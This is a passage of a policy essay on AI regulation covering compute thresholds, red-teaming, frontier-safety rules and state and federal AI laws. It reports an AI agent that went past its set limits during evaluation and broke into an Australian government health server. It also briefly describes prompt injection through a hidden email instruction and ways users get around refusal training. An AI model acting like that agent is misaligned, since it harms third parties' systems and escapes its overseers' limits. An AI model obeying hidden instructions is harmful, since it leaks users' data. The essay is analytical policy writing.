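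Biden's order mostly used its computing threshold as a filter. Companies had to file reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company with a harmless model lost some time on paperwork. The bigger weakness was that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and go unreported. The order partly addressed this with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which took account of training data as well as computing power.

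*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a more detailed criticism. Friedler did not write it, but her former White House colleague Suresh Venkatasubramanian did, along with Jennifer Wang, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, the law professor who wrote *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* with her. The four argued that a compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot built with little compute and cover a harmless climate model. They added that by 2025 developers had matched the best systems using far less compute, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence.

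Wang and colleagues also expected companies to design products to fall outside any technical definition. They cited seed producers, who responded to European Union rules on crops altered by one kind of genetic engineering by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. The rules did not cover the resulting crops, which may be at least as risky.

Legislators still use compute thresholds. The 10^26 reporting rule lapsed along with Biden's order, but the EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and attaches heavier duties, including model evaluations. California adopted 10^26 in SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Thresholds have lasted partly because they are easy to write into law and to check. But the objection about cheaper training has become stronger since 2023, and it applies to any threshold that legislators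 don't keep revising.

### What red-teaming can find

The commentary also objected that the order made red-teaming the "singular" accountability mechanism for generative AI. Friedler had examined the method that October in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a Data & Society policy brief written with Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Jacob Metcalf and Chen.

Part of their evidence came from DEFCON, a large computer security conference. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people there tried to break language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Participants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, grouped according to the principles of the Blueprint. The challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, pose as a licensed therapist, or assert that some group of people is worth less than others. Judges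 accepted about half of the submissions as successful. Participants extracted the credit card number more than a thousand times.

Friedler, Singh and colleagues concluded that red-teaming works for well-defined flaws in a technical system, but cannot properly assess harms that depend on how people use the system. The credit card number is a good target because everyone can agree on whether the model revealed it. But if a model gives two groups different answers, people may disagree about whether the difference is unfair, and finding more examples cannot settle that. The DEFCON organizers also fixed the list of challenges in advance, so participants could not discover a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

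The brief also warned against treating a passed test as a seal of approval, because testers only learn about the inputs they try. It recommended combining red-teaming with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. It also called for outsiders to have full access to the system, and for testers to disclose what they find and what they could not assess. Before testing begins, it said, the organization should have the staff and money to fix problems and, if the system is already in use, a way to help people it has harmed.

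By these standards, red-teaming suits the risks on the order's list better than it suits discrimination. Testers can define fairly clearly what it means for a model to find and exploit a software flaw. But the warning about seals of approval is more serious for these risks, because a single missed failure could be disastrous.

The commentary's word "singular" also needs qualifying. Red-teaming results were the only test results the order required companies to report, but it also required them to report on security and directed NIST to write broader risk guidance for generative AI. Supporters of frontier regulation also wanted more than red-teaming. Anderljung and colleagues called for risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring after release. Their list overlaps a good deal with the brief's, although they had different harms in mind.

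### Does generative AI need its own rules?

Friedler, Haven and Chen's last objection was to the order's separate rules for generative AI. They suggested that OMB's approach might have been better, because its draft memo focused on potential harms and required the same protections for generative AI as for any other kind. They wanted private companies to apply the full range of accountability measures to generative systems, which would have given the makers of large models more duties than the order did.

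Wang and colleagues agree that most rules should depend on what a system is used for and what it does to people. But they also found that generative AI is harder to govern with the older tools. A program that predicts loan defaults has one task, so an evaluator can test its predictions on past loans it wasn't trained on. A chatbot has many tasks, often with no single right answer, and a customer can change its behavior after release by training it further or giving it new instructions.

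California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess before release whether a large model could cause or enable critical harm. The four authors doubted that anyone could determine this by testing a model apart from its uses. The same problem affects Friedler's proposed duty of care. Developers can test a chatbot for medical misinformation, as she told California legislators, but they cannot foresee every use their customers will invent. Courts generally don't hold a telephone maker responsible for crimes people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues still think model developers should bear some responsibility, because there are few of them and they control the core of the system.

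The paper then allows an exception that the 2023 commentary does not discuss. Rules based on a technology's own features can be justified as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules based on use are demonstrably impractical for the risk.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of such a rule outweigh its harms.

One of the paper's examples is catastrophic harm, including AI-assisted bioweapons and loss of control over advanced systems. The paper compares this with nuclear power, where governments regulate reactors without waiting for a meltdown. It also applies the exception to present harms, suggesting that lawmakers might require image generators to block fake sexual images of real people.

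The second condition is difficult to apply. Wang and colleagues say the harm should be "plausible and evidence-based," but also that there is often little or no historical data on catastrophic harms. They don't explain how much evidence would be enough.

For bioweapons, they propose looking at every step an attacker has to take: forming a plan, working out the biology, obtaining materials, growing and testing the pathogen, and releasing it. AI could supply missing knowledge, speed up the work or suggest ingredients that nobody controls. AI alone would not provide a laboratory, so governments can also screen sales of biological materials and license researchers. Biden's order had done some of this by calling for a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA. It also told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from sellers that followed the framework.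 These rules applied regardless of the AI model's size.

Venkatasubramanian's public comments are more dismissive than the paper. In a July 2025 video interview, he was asked about fears that AI would destroy creativity, eliminate jobs or take over the planet. Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI's opportunities, threats* (2025) paraphrases him as believing that many of these fears are overblown. He said AI is "not alive. It's not conscious. It's us." He also said that the systems of the time gave "B-minus / C-plus answers" and were unlikely to replace people whose work takes creativity or experience.

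Models have improved a lot since then, so his grade is out of date. His point about consciousness does not answer the argument about losing control, which requires only that a system pursue the wrong goal effectively. His two positions are still compatible, because someone can think an AI takeover unlikely and want precautions against it when the damage would be so great and irreversible. Friedler has not said publicly whether she would accept the exception for catastrophic risks. The closest she has come is the phrase "potentially useful."

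## The case for frontier-safety rules and the evidence on the disagreement

Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper probably supplied the criteria in Biden's order, proposed frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies and wrote that governments should also urgently address the risks of current systems. They saw value in rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, but thought these rules would not cover some of the most severe risks.

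### Why act before release?

Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, because specific skills can appear abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, though they note that other researchers dispute such jumps. Skills can also emerge after release, when customers train the model further, connect it to a search engine or find a better way to phrase a request. A regulator that oversees only hospitals and power stations could miss the person who first discovers a dangerous skill.

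Even a known danger is hard to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the training. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends the owner's data elsewhere. Harmful requests often look harmless, because a propaganda campaign needs the same copywriting as a company newsletter.

Models also spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a copy costs far less. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model that February, and within a week people had posted copies on public websites. The next month, Stanford researchers used outputs from an OpenAI model to turn LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. A criminal with a copy of a dangerous model won't comply with rules that require an impact assessment, and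 someone could steal a model before its developer releases it.

The paper therefore proposes duties for developers that begin before a model is released. Governments would set safety standards, require companies to report on advanced models, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licenses. A risk assessment would determine whether a company could release a model and with what restrictions, if any. These proposals go well beyond Biden's order, which required only reports.

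The proposal excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. One of the paper's examples is a drug-discovery program that listed more than 40,000 candidate molecules after researchers instructed it to look for poisons. Someone who builds a tool like that to cause harm knows its purpose, so more targeted laws can deal with them.

The argument needs only a general-purpose model that could do severe damage and a developer who might not know it, so it doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. The capability closest to the existential-risk argument is evading human control. According to the paper, it was unclear whether models would develop that way, but it seemed "rash to dismiss the possibility."

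The paper's reasoning creates a problem for its own remedy. If dangerous skills can go undetected, a test before release can miss them, and the paper concedes that testing a general-purpose model exhaustively is nearly impossible. Friedler and her co-authors made much the same point about red-teaming. Outside scrutiny and monitoring after release help, but no one can recall a model that people have already copied.

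### Common causes

Brauner and Chan (2023), who volunteered on the extinction statement and collected signatures for it, tried to bring the camps together by arguing in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have some of the same causes. One is that engineers do not know how to make a system do exactly what they intend. For example, a program meant to direct health care to the neediest patients used past spending to measure need. Less money had been spent on Black patients because of racism, so the program discriminated against them.

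Another cause is competition or pressure to save money, combined with too little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expected the same pressures to lead organizations to give AI systems more control as the systems improve.

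They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more funding for research on safety and social effects. Friedler supports versions of the audits and the human review. She also sets red lines, much as they want to avoid uses such as autonomous weapons.

The overlap has limits. Monitoring large amounts of computing power would probably not have found the Dutch system. A hospital can correct the health program by choosing a better measure of need, but Brauner and Chan worry most about systems that nobody could control.

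Brauner and Chan published three months before Friedler's commentary with Haven and Chen, and were not answering her. No direct debate between Friedler and an advocate of frontier rules is well known.

### Are catastrophic risks still speculative?

When Friedler and her co-authors called the fear that AI would end humanity overblown, even Anderljung's group thought that no existing general-purpose model was dangerous enough to need the rules they proposed. It is no longer safe to assume that models' hacking abilities fall short of that level of danger.

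In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software.

This is fairly close to what the frontier paper described. Anthropic said that a general-purpose model had acquired a dangerous skill, and that the time to act was before everyone could use it. The company made that decision itself, and in June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. But the episode provides little evidence about the risk of extinction. Hackers can do terrible damage to a hospital or a power grid, but defenders can still repair the software. Anderljung and colleagues thought AI might even help defenders more than attackers, if defenders were quicker to find and fix the flaws.

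An incident at OpenAI bears more directly on loss of control. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, was assigned to research medical spending. In June 2026 it broke into an Australian government website, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent pursued its task past the limits people had set, which on a small scale resembles part of what people who fear extinction predict. The incident doesn't establish that the agent had lasting aims of its own, and OpenAI's staff were still able to investigate.

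Models with dangerous hacking skills and agents that break into other people's computers are therefore no longer speculative. Extinction is still speculative because it would require abilities to keep growing, control to fail at a much larger scale, and people to be unable to recover. No incident so far has tested whether people could recover, and one that did would come too late to inform a law. Demanding a documented case before regulating this risk is in effect deciding not to regulate it.

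### Does the fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

People can accept that a danger is real and still object to the attention it gets. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to oppose bias in software, argued in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms over existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

Few people on either side had checked whether this was happening. In late 2023, a writer who worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the existential-risk side looked at five kinds of evidence: new policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, charitable grants and a comparison with environmentalism.

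In the most formal test, the writer used search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches for Buolamwini's organization rose by about 0.3 of a standard deviation and searches about copyright fell by about the same amount.

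Most of the other evidence also suggested that attention to extinction risk had not crowded out present harms. Critics who focus on present harms seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. That year the Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to organizations such as Buolamwini's, and ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as frontier models. The British summit was an exception, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The writer considered this weak evidence of crowding out, because a global summit naturally deals with global dangers.

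This evidence is better than the earlier bare assertions, but it's still thin. The statistical model assumes that nothing unmeasured affected interest in both subjects, which the writer conceded was untrue. It also gave the odd result that more interest in existential risk appeared to slightly reduce searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on that risk. Grants can take many months to arrange, so a change of priorities in 2023 might only appear later.

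The study also left out the scarcest resources, such as hearing days and investigators' time. The writer noted that members of Congress had introduced several bills on present harms in 2023, but introducing a bill takes very little effort. A better test would track committee time and enforcement budgets over several years.

People can agree that a danger is large and still disagree about whether a particular law would reduce it, and much of Friedler's disagreement with Biden's order was of this kind. The writer was therefore only partly right to conclude that the question of distraction was not very important because people who agreed on the size of each risk would stop arguing about it.

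### The Medicare breach under both kinds of rule

The rules Friedler favors mostly apply when a system affects what happens to a person, such as a patient or a job applicant, but the OpenAI agent broke into the Australian website without making a decision about anyone.

Information Age gives a timeline drawn from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Canberra time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file.

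OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed the responsible agency at an address for tips from the public, and no one noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

The damage was slight. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) that the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. He added that the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with an outsider running instructions on the server. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that the access had occurred during internal training and evaluation.

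Rules like the OMB memos would not have applied even if Australia had adopted them, because they govern a government agency's own use of AI and this AI agent belonged to a private company. A law on automated decisions, such as Colorado's, would not have applied either, because the agent did not approve a loan, rank a patient, or help anyone else do so. OMB's definition of high-impact AI does cover critical infrastructure, but an official who classified this agent by its task would have considered it a harmless research assistant.

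The duty of care that Friedler proposed to California comes closer, because it would cover general-purpose models. However, it requires testing before anyone uses a system, and this agent did its damage while OpenAI was still training and evaluating its models. Legislators could extend the duty to a company's own experiments, and it would still be based on effects rather than size. But they would first have to anticipate the danger and write a rule for software that can act on other people's computers.

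A model-based rule would at least have applied to the right company, if the model was above the threshold. If Biden's order had still been in force, OpenAI would have had to report any tests of the model's hacking ability, which might have alerted the US government to the danger. But the reports would not have gone to the Australian government, and the order gave nobody the power to stop the run.

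A safety test before release would have come too late here as well. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to begin during development, which fits this case better. The most important precautions would have been fairly mundane: restricting what an agent can reach during testing, monitoring what it does, and telling the victim promptly when something goes wrong.

California's frontier law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But it defines those incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposed aggregated statistics probably would not count. A law meant to prevent catastrophes should also collect reports of smaller failures, since they may be the only warning.

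Ordinary law may still apply to the breach. An Australian taskforce is investigating whether it was illegal and whether existing laws are adequate. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### How each kind of rule has fared

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a landmark use-based law for private companies, never took effect. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the U.S. Justice Department both sued. The legislature rewrote the law before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The pressure on Colorado came from lawsuits and business objections, so its retreat is a weak example of extinction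 fears crowding out civil rights.

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, health care, insurance and public benefits. Companies must tell people when they use software to help make these decisions. If the software contributes to a rejection, the company must give the person a plain-language account of its role and a chance to correct inaccurate data. The law applies only if the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. This test is closer than OMB's "principal basis" test to the one Friedler wanted for federal agencies.

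PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) described the state's revision as shifting the focus of regulation from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This sounds like Friedler's advice to California, but she also wanted companies to test a system before using it. An explanation after a refusal helps only people who have already lost something and have time to pursue the matter.

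Enforcement may be light at first, because Colorado's attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

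California's regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day. They generally require a company to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, much as the Blueprint recommended. But they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, so a company can avoid them by having someone who understands the output, and has the authority to change the decision, review it properly.

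Frontier-safety laws have survived partly because they require less. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers, but companies don't need the state's permission to release a model. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and AI Law Tracker lists its effective date as January 1, 2027. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires the licenses that Anderljung's group considered.

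The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law preempts, or displaces, a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

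Congress could settle the matter, but it has moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A House draft in June would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and would ban state laws about model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senate negotiators wanted to go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described their draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

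The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI. As written, the bill is therefore a greater threat to laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act than to Colorado's. On November 19, one of its sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, called instead for a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast notes that they will have to settle who decides whether a state's law is "more protective".
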